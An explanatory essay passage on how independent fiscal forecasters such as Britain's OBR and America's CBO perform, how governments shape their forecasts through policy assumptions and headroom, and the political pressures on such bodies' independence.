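| Inflation (%) | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
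| Borrowing, 2024-25 (% of GDP) | 5.2 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 3.1 |

Across the three horizons, the OBR's borrowing forecasts missed by an average of 1.9% of GDP, and those of outside forecasters by 2.1%. The average error for growth was 0.6 percentage points for the OBR and 0.5 for the outside forecasters. Most of the borrowing error was therefore common to all of them, and a forecaster independent of ministers would probably not have avoided it.

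The OBR's two-year forecasts were 0.7 points too high on growth and 1.5 points too low on inflation, while outside forecasters came within 0.1 points of both outturns. The OBR attributes its errors to not foreseeing how long inflation would last. The outside forecasters also used different interest rate assumptions, which may explain some of the gap. One year of data is not enough to tell whether the OBR's errors came from a bad model or bad luck.

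Public discussion of budget forecasts seldom allows for errors this large. A columnist in the New Statesman (2025) wrote that headlines on that year's spring forecast focused on a swing from a £9.9 billion surplus to a £4.1 billion deficit four years ahead. The OBR had missed borrowing by more than four times that swing over a single year. According to a 2023 OBR working paper, single-point forecasts "are almost certain to be wrong".

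### The productivity recovery that did not come

Over longer periods, the OBR's most persistent error has been overestimating growth in productivity, meaning output per hour worked. British productivity grew by about 2% a year before the financial crisis of 2008 and barely grew for years afterwards. The OBR's early forecasts showed growth recovering towards the old rate within a few years. Each time it didn't, the next forecast started from a lower level of productivity and showed another recovery.

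Nobody has to want a high number to produce this pattern. Suppose a forecaster gives weight $w$ to the old growth rate and the rest to the recent one:

$$f = w\,g_{old} + (1-w)\,g_{recent}$$

With an old rate of 2%, a recent rate of 0.5% and a weight of $w = 0.6$ on the old rate, the forecast is 1.4%. If growth stays at 0.5%, the forecast is 0.9 points too high, and the error repeats every year until the forecaster lowers $w$. Cutting $w$ to 0.3 halves the error. But if growth had returned to 2%, a forecaster using 0.3 would have under-predicted it by 1.05 points, compared with 0.6 points for one using 0.6. In the early years after the crisis, an economist could honestly have defended either weight.

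*Why does the OBR keep making large forecasting errors* (University of Oxford, 2026) argues that the OBR's model adapts too slowly when the economy shifts several times in succession. It tests a method that adjusts faster. Before the pandemic, this method did substantially better than the OBR for forecasts more than about five quarters ahead, and with results extended through 2025, its advantage grew with the length of the forecast. This is good evidence that the OBR held on to its assumption that growth would recover for too long. However, a method that gives more weight to recent growth will do well while growth stays low, and it would do worse after a real recovery.

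The OBR first made a large correction in November 2017, cutting its forecast of productivity growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year. In the report carried by WDEZ, Allan Monks of JP Morgan recalled the OBR saying that its evaluation report had foreshadowed that cut. The July 2025 evaluation, which showed an average error of 0.7 points five years ahead, raised expectations of another cut. That November, the OBR lowered its medium-term forecast of productivity growth by 0.3 points to 1%, and on the same day it published a separate paper on how it forecasts productivity.

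If forecast growth is revised down by 0.3 percentage points a year for five years, output ends up about 1.5% smaller than first forecast. With receipts of £1,139 billion, as in 2024-25, the government would lose roughly £17 billion a year by the end of that period, more than the £9.9 billion surplus that made headlines in spring 2025.

Regular evaluation helped correct the forecasts, since both downgrades followed evaluations that had pointed to the problem. But the first downgrade took seven years. In the meantime, chancellors planned taxes and spending on the basis of growth that did not occur, just as they would have if a minister had inflated the forecast.

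A political motive is hard to find. The OBR's leaders gained nothing from giving a chancellor optimistic long-run forecasts, and banks and research institutes made the same mistake. But these outside forecasters may have taken their long-run assumptions from the OBR, or they and the OBR's forecasters may all have learned economics during the same decades of steady growth. The second explanation seems more likely to matter, and it would make the error harder to correct, because changing who appoints the OBR's chair would not remove it.

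Moving the forecast from the Treasury to the OBR can have removed only the optimism that the Treasury added to that of other forecasters. Frankel and Schreger found that ministries add little optimism to growth forecasts. The OBR's forecasts are similar to those of outside forecasters, which suggests that it also adds little. This similarity does not show how much the Treasury used to add, so the OBR's record is better evidence that its forecasts are free of political bias than that they are less biased overall than the Treasury's were.

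### Critics who find the OBR too gloomy

Some critics say the OBR underrates what public spending does for the economy. The dispute concerns fiscal multipliers, which measure how much a change in spending or tax raises demand. The OBR names the New Economics Foundation, a left-leaning think tank, and the economists Rob Calvert Jump and Jo Michell among those who suggest that its multipliers are too low and fade too fast. It starts from these values, and adjusts them to fit the state of the economy:

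| Years after the change | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public investment | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Welfare and similar spending | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Day-to-day departmental spending | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Tax | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

An extra £10 billion of public investment adds £10 billion to GDP at first, £4.3 billion two years later and nothing after five years. A fiscal rule that applies to a year near the end of the forecast therefore counts the full cost of borrowing to invest but almost none of the extra demand. The same investment would look more affordable if the multipliers faded more slowly.

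The OBR reasons that higher government demand eventually displaces private activity as wages, interest rates and the exchange rate adjust. It also points out that its multipliers cover only demand, while other institutions often include effects on the economy's capacity, which the OBR counts separately. It judged that the increase in public investment announced in October 2024 could raise potential output by 1.1% in the long run if governments kept it up. Within five years, though, it expected lower private investment and the effect of higher employer National Insurance on labour supply to offset most of the gain.

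The OBR used the October 2024 budget to check its short-run fiscal multipliers. The budget raised borrowing by £35 billion in 2025-26, which the OBR judged would add 0.6 percentage points to demand. This was 0.2 points less than its published multipliers implied, because the economy was close to capacity. The OBR forecast growth of 2% for 2025, but the economy grew by 1.4%, a shortfall about as large as the expected boost from the stimulus. The OBR concluded that it was unlikely to have set its multipliers too low.

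Growth in any year is the sum of what would have happened anyway, $B$, and the effect of the policy, $M$. The OBR forecast roughly

$$B + M = 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0$$

while the outturn tells us only that the true $B + M$ was 1.4. The stimulus could have done more than the OBR assumed if growth without it would have been below 0.8%. The OBR accepts that US trade policy, energy prices or a shutdown at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover may have weakened the economy by more than it had allowed for. It also says that one year's data can't settle the cause.

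The result is evidence against the critics' view of the size of the first-year effect. It does not yet show how fast the effect fades, which matters more for a fiscal rule tested several years ahead. The OBR examined similar complaints about the 2010 spending cuts in its reports from 2012 to 2017 and found limited evidence for them, but it calls all such estimates highly uncertain. The OBR could be too pessimistic about public investment and still be too optimistic about productivity.

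### CBO, the White House and private forecasters

CBO's latest budget evaluation covers fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. CBO compared the actual results with two earlier projections, after updating them for laws that Congress had passed since. Errors are in billions of dollars, and a minus sign means the projection was too low.

| | Outturn | Error of June 2024 projection | Error of January 2025 projection |
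|---|---|---|---|
| Revenues | 5,235 | −334 | −203 |
| Outlays (spending) | 7,016 | −121 | −102 |
| Deficit | 1,782 | +214 | +101 |
| Deficit without customs duties | 1,977 | +95 | −13 |

CBO's June 2024 projection of the deficit was too high by 0.7% of GDP. More than half of that error came from customs duties, which brought in about $118 billion more than projected after President Trump raised tariffs. CBO could not have anticipated the tariff increases because its baseline assumes existing law and policy. Excluding customs duties, its January 2025 deficit projection was almost exactly right, but only because CBO had underestimated both revenues and outlays by about $100 billion.

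These errors are all smaller than or close to CBO's past averages, including its 3% average error for outlays. Excluding later policy changes, the OBR's error for 2024-25 was about 1.4% of GDP, not far from CBO's average deficit error of 1.1%. The two bodies' short-range accuracy may therefore not differ much, but one year of British data is too little to rank them.

The more useful evidence on bias compares different forecasters' predictions for the same period. CBO (2025) compares the agency's economic forecasts, some from as early as 1976, with those of the administration and two collections of private forecasts, the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the Blue Chip consensus. It examines the first two years and the first five years of each forecast. The forecasts span administrations of both parties, which helps distinguish a general White House bias from one president's optimism.

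In September 2025, CBO expected growth of 2.2% in 2026 and about 1.8% a year after that, according to the CRFB's *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*. The forecasts of the Federal Reserve and most outside economists were close to CBO's, but the president's Office of Management and Budget expected about 3% a year. Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* also found that the administration's forecast was well above both CBO's and the median professional forecast in the later years.

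If growth is 1.8% a year, the White House forecast will have been 1.2 points too high, and CBO and the private forecasters will have been about right. If growth is 3%, the White House will have been right, and CBO and the private forecasters will both have been too pessimistic.

An excess of 1.2 points a year adds up to about 3.6% of GDP after three years. Federal revenue is roughly 17% of GDP, so a budget based on the White House figure would project more revenue in the third year than one based on CBO's. The difference would be about 0.6% of GDP, or around $190 billion at the economy's present size.

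The gap doesn't by itself prove political bias. An administration's forecast normally assumes that Congress will pass the president's proposals, while CBO assumes that current law continues. The president's economists may also sincerely expect tax cuts and deregulation to raise growth. But private forecasters could also account for the likely effects of those policies, and their forecasts were close to CBO's. The optimism that Frankel found in earlier American budget forecasts makes the innocent explanation less convincing.

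CBO has a stronger claim than the OBR to being less biased than its government's own forecasters, because Congress can compare CBO's forecasts with the administration's for the same years and check both against outside forecasts. CBO's growth forecasts are also close to those of private economists, which is good evidence that it doesn't shade them to please Congress. That closeness offers much less protection against errors that the whole profession makes.

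## How governments shape an independent forecast through its assumptions

Ministers can no longer set the growth forecast, but the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) must base its budget forecast on their stated tax and spending plans. A government can therefore still improve the forecast budget balance by announcing a tax rise that it is unlikely to carry out.

### Conditional forecasts and predictions

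A conditional forecast, such as the OBR's or CBO's, takes announced policy or current law as given, while a prediction has to allow for everything the government might do instead. With $D$ for the deficit and $p_k$ for the probability that the government follows policy $k$:

$$\text{prediction} = \sum_k p_k\,E[D \mid k] \qquad\qquad \text{conditional forecast} = E[D \mid \text{announced policy}]$$

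The two agree if the government is certain to keep to its plans, or if its departures from them cancel out on average.

Suppose the invented country, with a GDP of 2,000 billion and a deficit limit of 3% of GDP, now has an unbiased forecasting office. Under current taxes, the office expects a deficit of 62 billion in the third year, 2 billion over the limit. The finance minister then promises a tax rise worth 5 billion for that year. The office thinks the tax rise has a one-in-five chance of happening, but the law requires the office to count the full amount.

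| | Revenue from the tax rise (billion) | Deficit (billion) | Compared with the limit of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published forecast | 5 | 57 | 3 below |
| The office's own expectation | 0.2 × 5 = 1 | 61 | 1 above |
| Most likely outcome | 0 | 62 | 2 above |

On average, the published deficit is 4 billion too low. If the minister makes the same promise every year, an evaluator will find a steady bias of 0.2% of GDP, even though the office correctly judged the economy, the tax and what the minister would do.

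There are good reasons for the restriction. Without it, forecasters would have to publish the odds that a minister will break a promise, which is a political judgement. It also gives legislators a fixed starting point for working out what a new measure would cost. The Congressional Budget Office uses its baseline this way and doesn't try to predict how Congress might amend the law.

Ministers decide what counts as policy. When they announce an "ambition", the OBR asks the Treasury whether it is firm policy, and leaves it out of the central forecast if it isn't. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published with the October budget, therefore excludes the cost of a planned National Care Service in England. The Health Foundation, a charity, has estimated that social care reform could cost between £3.5 billion and £17 billion a year. A government can leave expensive promises like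 this vague while announcing firm tax rises, and the central forecast will then include only the tax rises.

### Fuel duty rises that never come

Britain charges fuel duty in pence per litre, so inflation erodes it unless the government raises the rate. The stated policy is to raise it in line with inflation, and the OBR has to include the revenue in its forecasts. No government has raised it since January 2011.

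The OBR's *Fuel duty rates and policy risks to our forecast* (2016) listed nine occasions between 2011 and 2016 on which chancellors delayed or cancelled planned rises in fuel duty. According to the RAC Foundation's *Possible 23% rise in fuel duty under consideration* (2022), the OBR had to include in its November 2022 forecast a 23% rise for the following March, worth £5.7 billion in a year, which the government also cancelled. The government's *Fuel duty rates* notice, issued after the November 2025 budget, set out a further series of increases from September 2026, but ministers have since postponed them until July 2027.

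The OBR estimates that the freezes and a "temporary" 5p cut made in 2022 cost a total of £139 billion between 2010-11 and 2027-28, compared with stated policy. Keeping the rate frozen until 2029-30 would add £4.3 billion to borrowing, slightly more than the £4 billion by which all the measures in the October 2026 budget directly reduce borrowing in that year.

Chancellors could have fallen into postponing the promised rises without any plan to mislead. The latest freeze costs £1.4 billion, according to Eastern Eye's *Healey unveils budget with cost-of-living support and tax rises*, and it pleases drivers immediately. Cancelling the rises permanently would remove several billion pounds a year from forecast revenue, so postponing them again is easier.

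### Later spending plans and the test year

British departments have fixed budgets for only a few years. For later years, the government gives the OBR an assumption about total spending, which can be low because no department has yet had to accept its share. Under the October 2026 forecast, the government would need to spend another £11 billion in 2031-32 to avoid real-terms cuts to the day-to-day budgets of services it has not promised to protect.

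Torsten Bell, a Treasury minister, told the Treasury Committee in June 2026 that some spending plans from the 2010s had turned out too low. He thought this unsurprising, since governments had pencilled in further cuts on top of deep ones. He argued that today's plans are more plausible because they follow a £50 billion increase in departments' current spending. The government has also moved the test of its fiscal rule from five years ahead to three, so the test year should fall within the period for which departments have budgets. The OBR agrees that this will reduce the risk of plans being too low, but only from the next spending review. The test year is currently 2029-30, for which departments don't yet have day-to-day budgets.

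A rule that applies to a single year also gives a government a reason to raise revenue in that year. The Conservative peer John Redwood, in *The OBR does not help control debt and deficits*, accused the Treasury of doing this with a tax rise on pension saving that starts in 2029-30. He said it would bring in twice as much in its first year as in later ones, and called it "creative accounting on a grand scale". The date alone doesn't prove his charge, because employers need time to change their payrolls. Bell also told the committee that the measure would prevent an erosion of the tax base that would matter greatly in 15 years' time. But promised tax rises are less certain when another government may have to carry them out, and the Resolution Foundation's *Fiscal events and how to avoid them* noted that ministers had planned several around the likely date of the next general election.

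Accounting rules block some ways of exploiting the test year. Changes to payment dates for people who file tax returns will bring an extra £17 billion of cash into 2029-30. The OBR expects statisticians to remove this effect from the borrowing figures, so it won't help the government meet its main target.

### Tax cuts written to expire

CBO has to assume that a tax cut with an end date will end, even if everyone in Congress expects to renew it. In 2017, for example, Congress allowed a tax bill to add at most $1.5 trillion to deficits over ten years, and the bill's sponsors stayed within that limit partly by ending most of the personal income tax cuts after 2025. CBO's later baselines therefore included extra revenue from 2026 onwards. In May 2024, CBO estimated that extending the expiring provisions would add about $4.6 trillion to deficits over the next decade, including interest. Congress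 made most of them permanent in 2025.

During the 2025 debate over extending the 2017 tax cuts, Senate leaders measured the extension against a baseline in which the cuts never expired, so it appeared to cost almost nothing. The expiry date they ignored had made the original cuts look cheap in 2017. CBO still published the extension's cost compared with current law, but its estimates are only advisory.

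### Why thin headroom matters

Questionable assumptions matter most when a government is close to breaking its fiscal rule. The OBR expects the British government to meet its main target in 2029-30 by a margin of £15 billion. It also expects receipts and spending to reach around £1.5 trillion each by the end of the forecast, so a 1% fall in receipts or rise in spending would roughly eliminate that margin.

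In the invented country, published headroom is 3 billion and revenue is about 800 billion. If the office lowers its revenue forecast by 1%, or 8 billion, the minister has to find 5 billion to stay within the limit, or 8 billion to restore the headroom. With headroom of 20 billion, the minister would not have had to act. If the office raises its revenue forecast by 1%, the minister can cut taxes by 8 billion and still show 3 billion of headroom. A minister who always keeps headroom at 3 billion therefore has to change policy by as much as the forecast changes.

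In March 2025, after a worse OBR forecast eliminated her headroom, the chancellor restored it to £9.9 billion, partly with welfare cuts. The OBR counted the savings from these cuts, but she later could not get the cuts through Parliament.

Her successor, John Healey, reacted differently in October 2026. When higher interest rates and energy prices worsened the forecast, he let headroom fall from £24 billion to £15 billion. "That's what a buffer is for," he told Parliament, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Chancellor offers billions of pounds of help for households* (2026). The OBR put the chance of meeting the target at 56%, down from 59% in November 2025, when headroom was £22 billion. The chance fell only slightly because forecasts three years ahead typically miss by more than either amount of headroom.

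### Rounds between the OBR and the Treasury

The Treasury sees the OBR's numbers long before the public does. Sousa (2025) describes the usual process in *A proposal for reforming the UK's fiscal policy process*. The OBR first makes a "pre-measures" forecast, which leaves out new policies. In recent years it has produced this forecast in three rounds, adding newer data each time and sending each version to the Treasury. The Treasury then proposes measures, the OBR estimates their effects, and the Treasury revises its package before a second exchange.

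In 2026, the main steps were:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 18 September | The OBR sends the chancellor its final pre-measures forecast. |
| 25 September | The Treasury sends a first package of measures. |
| 2 October | The OBR returns a forecast that includes them. |
| 9 October | The Treasury settles all measures large enough to affect the economic forecast. |
| 16 October | The OBR sends its final economic forecast. |
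| 20 October | The OBR sends a near-final budget forecast, and the Treasury settles the remaining measures. |
| 22 October | The OBR sends the finished forecast. |
| 28 October | The chancellor presents the budget, and the OBR publishes its forecast. |

This sequence protects the OBR's underlying judgements, because the OBR normally makes no further changes to the pre-measures forecast except to add the effects of policy. But the chancellor can adjust the package after each reply until the headroom looks right, so the published headroom is partly a policy choice.

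The Treasury can also use what it knows to influence public debate. Sousa counted at least 14 *Financial Times* articles between August and mid-November 2025 that relied largely on briefing by Treasury insiders. The OBR delivered its final pre-measures forecast on 31 October. On 4 November, the chancellor hinted at a rise in income tax, and by 13 November she had dropped the idea. People in government attributed the reversal to better OBR forecasts, although the last one predated her hint. The OBR could not publicly correct the story at the time.

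The Treasury asked for only one pre-measures round for the October 2026 budget, but it also had an early OBR assessment from July, and it held the final pre-measures forecast for 40 days before the budget, compared with 26 days in 2025. Sousa proposes that the OBR publish the final pre-measures forecast three weeks before the budget. Outsiders could then see how much of the headroom came from newly announced measures, though the OBR would still have to take the government's promises at face value.

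### Who is responsible for the policy

The welfare cuts led Harriett Baldwin, who chaired the Treasury Committee's June hearing, to ask whether the pass-or-fail test meant the OBR was driving policy. Bell agreed that British debate focuses too much on a single estimate for a single year, but he defended the rule as an anchor that people can rely on. He also said governments are free to reject the OBR's forecast as the basis for their decisions, although none has done so.

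The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Fortifying the fiscal framework report published* (2026) gives a fuller defence, describing the OBR as a referee that assesses whether a government has met its own rules. Ministers who think the OBR underrates a policy can adopt it anyway, and if they are right, the benefits will show up in later forecasts.

This defence is right that the chancellor is responsible, since the chancellor chooses the rule, the margin and the spending plans. It is less convincing about how free a chancellor is in practice. Suppose a chancellor with £15 billion of headroom borrows £20 billion a year for a policy that the OBR expects to have no effect on growth. The forecast would immediately show the government breaking its rule, even if the policy paid for itself ten years later. The chancellor could still go ahead, but would have to accept the breach or change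 the rule.

### Scenarios, warnings and wider margins

Both bodies publish alternative scenarios. CBO regularly shows the effects of policies that Congress has discussed, and the OBR shows what a longer fuel duty freeze would cost. Readers can see from these figures how much depends on a doubtful promise. But the OBR uses its central forecast to judge whether the government meets the British fiscal rule, so a government can meet it however bad the alternatives look.

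The OBR can also warn that a plan is unrealistic. It wrote of the planned fuel duty rises that "in practice, these policies have rarely been implemented". ConservativeHome's *Fuel duty looks set to become a 4 billion black hole* (2024) took this as a sign that the OBR did not believe its own forecast. The OBR had flagged the risk in 2016 and 2022, and the freeze has continued. A chancellor can easily ignore a warning that leaves the official forecast unchanged.

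After serious problems with the information the OBR received for its March 2024 forecast, the Treasury agreed to report to it every quarter on the pressures on departmental budgets. The OBR can use these reports to judge how much departments will actually spend in the current year, but they don't help with years for which no budgets exist.

The Lords committee wants governments to keep much larger margins against their fiscal targets. The OBR estimates that a margin of about £25 billion would give a 60% chance of meeting the main target, and about £50 billion would give a 70% chance. Raising the margin from £15 billion to £50 billion would require £35 billion of tax rises or spending cuts, and a later chancellor could use it for tax cuts or new spending.

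A wider margin also leaves the bias in place. Judging by the OBR's probabilities, removing the planned fuel duty rises would lower the chance of meeting the target by only about two percentage points. However, errors about the economy can go either way, while cancelling a planned tax rise nearly always increases borrowing. A chancellor could even create the wider margin by promising more tax rises for later years. Ministers could also use such promises to meet the committee's proposed commitment that debt should normally be lower in the third year of the forecast than in the first.

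## Whether independence survives political pressure

A chancellor who keeps promising fuel duty rises makes the forecast less useful, but other politicians have attacked the forecaster itself. A body's independence when it opens is separate from its durability, meaning whether it stays independent once people in power want to silence or abolish it. Hungary's first fiscal council had strong legal protection but lasted only about two years, while the Dutch CPB has lasted since 1945 with little legal protection.

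### Six threats

| Threat | What it takes | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing the body | Announcing a policy without asking for a forecast | OBR, September 2022 |
| Leaving posts empty | Delaying a nomination | OBR, December 2025 to July 2026 |
| Discrediting it | Repeating an accusation in public | CBO, 2025 |
| Replacing its leaders | Choosing an ally when a post falls vacant | US Government Accountability Office, 2026 |
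| Cutting its money | Winning a budget vote | US Office of Technology Assessment, 1995 |
| Abolishing it | Changing the law | Hungary's fiscal council, 2010 |

Abolition is normally the only method that requires changing the law that set up the body, so legal protection helps least against the methods that take the least effort. Those methods are also the easiest to deny. A slow nomination may be sabotage or ordinary delay, and outsiders usually can't tell which. Nothing on the public record suggests that the Treasury left the OBR without a chair on purpose.

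### The British fiscal statement of September 2022

Liz Truss became prime minister on 6 September 2022. On 23 September her chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year, on top of a large subsidy for energy bills. The OBR had sent him a draft forecast on his first day and offered to update it in time for the statement, but he didn't commission one. This was legal because the 2011 Act required two forecasts a year and left the timing to the chancellor.

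The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose by more than a percentage point within days, and the pound fell to a record low against the dollar. On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of bonds to steady the market. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor reversed most of the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October. The OBR's next forecast came out in November. Richard Hughes, then the OBR's chair, told the Treasury Committee that his staff had to produce it so quickly that it was only 60 pages long.

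Lenders had plenty of reasons to sell government bonds apart from the government's decision to ignore the OBR. The tax cuts were large, nobody knew what the energy subsidy would cost, American interest rates were rising, and the Bank of England had confirmed the day before that it would start selling bonds itself. Pension funds then had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. An OBR forecast would have shown much higher borrowing and might have alarmed lenders just as much. The lack of one probably made things worse, since lenders had to guess how much the government would borrow and had reason to suspect that ministers feared what a forecast would show, but the size of that effect is unknown.

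Parliament passed the Budget Responsibility Act in 2024 to prevent a repeat. The Act requires the government to request a forecast before announcing measures above a threshold, which the Charter for Budget Responsibility sets at 1% of GDP, now about £30 billion. Kwarteng's package was well above that level, but a government could still announce a £20 billion tax cut on its own without requesting a forecast.

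The penalty for ignoring the law is publicity, so a chancellor would find it hard to hide the cost of a package as large as Kwarteng's but could still go ahead with it. A government with a secure Commons majority could also raise the threshold by amending the charter.

### The early release and the empty chair

On 26 November 2025, outsiders opened the OBR's forecast on its website, including details of the budget measures, before the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had begun her budget speech. Parallel Parliament's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025) records a minister telling MPs what the OBR's own investigation had found. The OBR had not used basic protections such as passwords or web addresses that nobody could guess, and two configuration errors had disabled the safeguards in its publishing software. The first user to open the forecast had already tried 32 times that morning,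 starting at around 5 a.m. Somebody also appeared to have opened the March 2025 forecast early. The investigators found no evidence of hostile cyber-activity, but called the release the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history.

Hughes resigned on 1 December, the day Parliament received the findings. There is no public evidence that anyone forced him out. He said he took full personal responsibility for a technical error, and the minister told MPs that the government valued the OBR's independence. The timing could still look suspicious, because the OBR had just disclosed how much headroom the chancellor knew she had when she warned of hard choices on 4 November, and MPs were accusing her of misleading the public. The OBR did most of the damage to itself, and it gave critics grounds for attack unrelated to the quality of its forecasts.

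The vacancy lasted until the following summer. In June 2026 the chancellor nominated Jonathan Haskel, a professor at Imperial College London who had served on the Bank of England's interest rate committee, and MPs confirmed him in July (OBR, 2026). The OBR still produced its March forecast, but two people made the judgements that three normally make.

After the Treasury took a long time to find a candidate, the Treasury Committee warned that a future committee could refuse to hurry its own decision. In November 2026 the chancellor also appointed two non-executive members (ABC Money, *Chancellor approves Jayne Almond and Ciaran Martin for OBR oversight board*, 2026). One of them, Ciaran Martin, founded the National Cyber Security Centre and had advised on the investigation into the early release.

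### Whether the OBR has too much power

Critics of the OBR object that unelected officials can set the terms of a budget. In November 2025, for example, the OBR lowered its estimate of future productivity growth, a judgement on which economists disagree, and this took £16 billion off forecast tax receipts. The chancellor then froze income tax thresholds for another three years. Voters, who can remove a chancellor, have no say over the three people who made that estimate. The OBR's discretion has also grown. Hughes told MPs that it now has an explicit legal right to disbelieve the government's plans for departmental spending and use a more realistic figure.

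Other critics say the system doesn't even deliver the discipline it was meant to deliver. Redwood, in *Why the UK's fiscal framework has failed*, points out that government debt is three times its 2010 level. Much of that debt came from the pandemic and from spending that ministers chose, neither of which a forecaster can stop. Still, the figure is evidence against the claim that an independent forecast is enough to keep borrowing down.

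Robert Chote, the OBR's first permanent chair, answered the complaint about the OBR's power by comparing it with other fiscal councils. He told the Treasury Committee that 18 of about 55 councils prepare forecasts. The forecast binds the government in only two countries, not including Britain. A chancellor can disagree with the OBR, explain why and present another view. He added that 42 of the 55 councils recommend policies, which the OBR is not allowed to do. In October 2026 the new chancellor, John Healey, told Parliament that Britain could "beat the forecasts again", according to Investment Week's *OBR cuts fiscal headroom to £15bn by 2029/30 after Middle East shock* (2026). He still based his budget on the OBR's figures.

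Chote is right about the law, but thin headroom and the memory of 2022 make chancellors reluctant to use the freedom it gives them. The OBR would have less influence if it only checked the Treasury's forecast, but Chote warned that councils with that role often struggle to get information. The Treasury now has to share information with the OBR to get a forecast.

MPs sided with Chote in September 2026. The Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026) rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence and argued that calls for reform often come from people who want room to spend more. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, dismissed the idea that the OBR is a "wielder of dark powers". She blamed chancellors who run very thin margins for the importance of its forecasts.

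The committee asked for one addition, a ten-year forecast alongside the five-year one. Some investments produce benefits too late to appear in a five-year forecast, and Douglas Elmendorf, the former CBO director, had told the committee that a longer one would let governments show them. The fiscal rules would still depend on the five-year figures. That restriction is sensible, given how inaccurate the OBR's growth forecasts have been even five years ahead. But a chancellor could quote the tenth-year figure in a speech, and the OBR would take the blame if it turned out wrong.

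The committee also wanted Parliament to debate the OBR's annual report on long-term risks, which looks 50 years ahead. Hughes said the government used to answer this report with more than 100 pages and now sends 10 to 20.

### Hungary's council after 2010

Hungary's parliament created a fiscal council in 2008, chaired by György Kopits, a former International Monetary Fund economist. Its three members had single nine-year terms and their own staff of analysts. In 2010 the Fidesz party won two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to rewrite any law and the constitution. The council criticised the new government's budget for 2011, and at the end of 2010 parliament removed its funding and staff.

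A different body then took over the name. Its members were the head of the central bank, the head of the state audit office and a chair chosen by the country's president, and it had almost no forecasting staff. Nine-year terms did not protect the original members, because parliament rewrote the law and so did not need to dismiss them. A former Fidesz member of parliament ran the audit office, and from 2013 the party's former economy minister ran the central bank.

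The new constitution gave the remade council a veto over parliament's budget whenever public debt is above half of GDP. The old council never had this power. Chote told MPs that only one of the world's fiscal councils can stall a budget. He didn't name it, but the description fits Hungary's. Hungary therefore strengthened its council's legal powers just as it removed the people most likely to use them. A ranking of councils by legal powers would count the new veto but not the change in membership.

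### Pressure on CBO

In June 2025 CBO estimated that President Trump's main tax bill would cut taxes by $3.7 trillion and add $2.4 trillion to deficits over ten years (Mascaro, Associated Press, 2025). The day before, White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt had called CBO "partisan and political". She cited as evidence that some CBO employees had donated to Democrats and none to Republicans since 2000, according to NOTUS's *Leavitt Dismisses CBO as a 'Partisan' Institution That Can't Be Trusted*. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise criticized CBO on different grounds, saying it has a history of underestimating the growth that tax cuts bring (Office of Steve Scalise, *Scalise Corrects Record on Faulty CBO Projections*, 2025).

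Scalise's complaint is the better one, because anyone can check it against CBO's record. Staff donations may show analysts' political preferences, but not whether their estimates are biased. The charge of Democratic bias was also hard to apply to CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, who had worked in George W. Bush's Treasury. A Democratic Senate leader and a Republican Speaker had jointly reappointed him, according to ExecutiveGov's *Congress Extends Phillip Swagel's Term as Budget Office Director*. Some conservatives also defended CBO. An article published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, accused Republican leaders of shifting the blame for an expensive bill and traced their campaign to a memo by Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House.

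Congress increased CBO's funding after the insults. In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026*, Swagel asked for $75.8 million, $5.8 million more than CBO had in 2025. In his testimony for fiscal year 2027, he asked for $76.3 million, $1.5 million more than in 2026. So CBO's funding rose nearly 7%, from about $70.0 million in 2025 to $74.8 million in 2026. The president's party controlled Congress, which gave CBO only $1 million less than it had requested for 2026.

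Other pressure on CBO continued in November 2025, when the House Budget Committee held an oversight hearing. Eight representatives, all Republicans, then sent further questions, which CBO addressed in *Answers to Questions for the Record Following a Hearing*. Such oversight is a normal part of Congress's job and can improve an agency's work, but refusing to share information with CBO is harder to defend. Defense Daily's *DoD Declined To Brief CBO On Golden Dome* reported that the Pentagon office building a national missile defence system had turned down CBO's repeated requests for a briefing. Congress had strengthened CBO's right to information in 2024, but CBO still depends on agencies to cooperate or on Congress to make them.

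The next test is the choice of a new director. Swagel announced in November 2026 that he would retire in January, when his term ends, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. Democrats won both chambers in that month's elections, so both of the incoming budget committee chairs, who will vet the candidates, are Democrats. The president has no part in the choice, so the danger is that the new majority will pick an ally.

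The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, is in a weaker position because the president nominates its head. In November 2026 Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office, to replace the acting head who had run the GAO since December 2025. The GAO had opened 39 investigations into claims that the administration had illegally withheld spending, so Ueland would take charge of inquiries into the administration he worked for.

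By law, a commission of ten members of Congress recommends at least three candidates to the president to head the GAO. FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn't be a White House 'lackey'* reported that two former GAO heads wrote that a Senate committee chair had instead asked for names to be sent to him. Ueland, the nominee, promised senators that he would be impartial. His nomination still faced obstacles in the outgoing Senate as of 24 November (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*). The leader of the Senate Democrats said his party would use a bipartisan process once it had the majority.

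### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to advise it on science and technology. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw its work. OTA published about 750 studies, on subjects from acid rain to missile defence. After Republicans won both chambers in 1994, with Gingrich as Speaker, Congress stopped OTA's funding, about $22 million a year, and the office closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so the office still exists in law.

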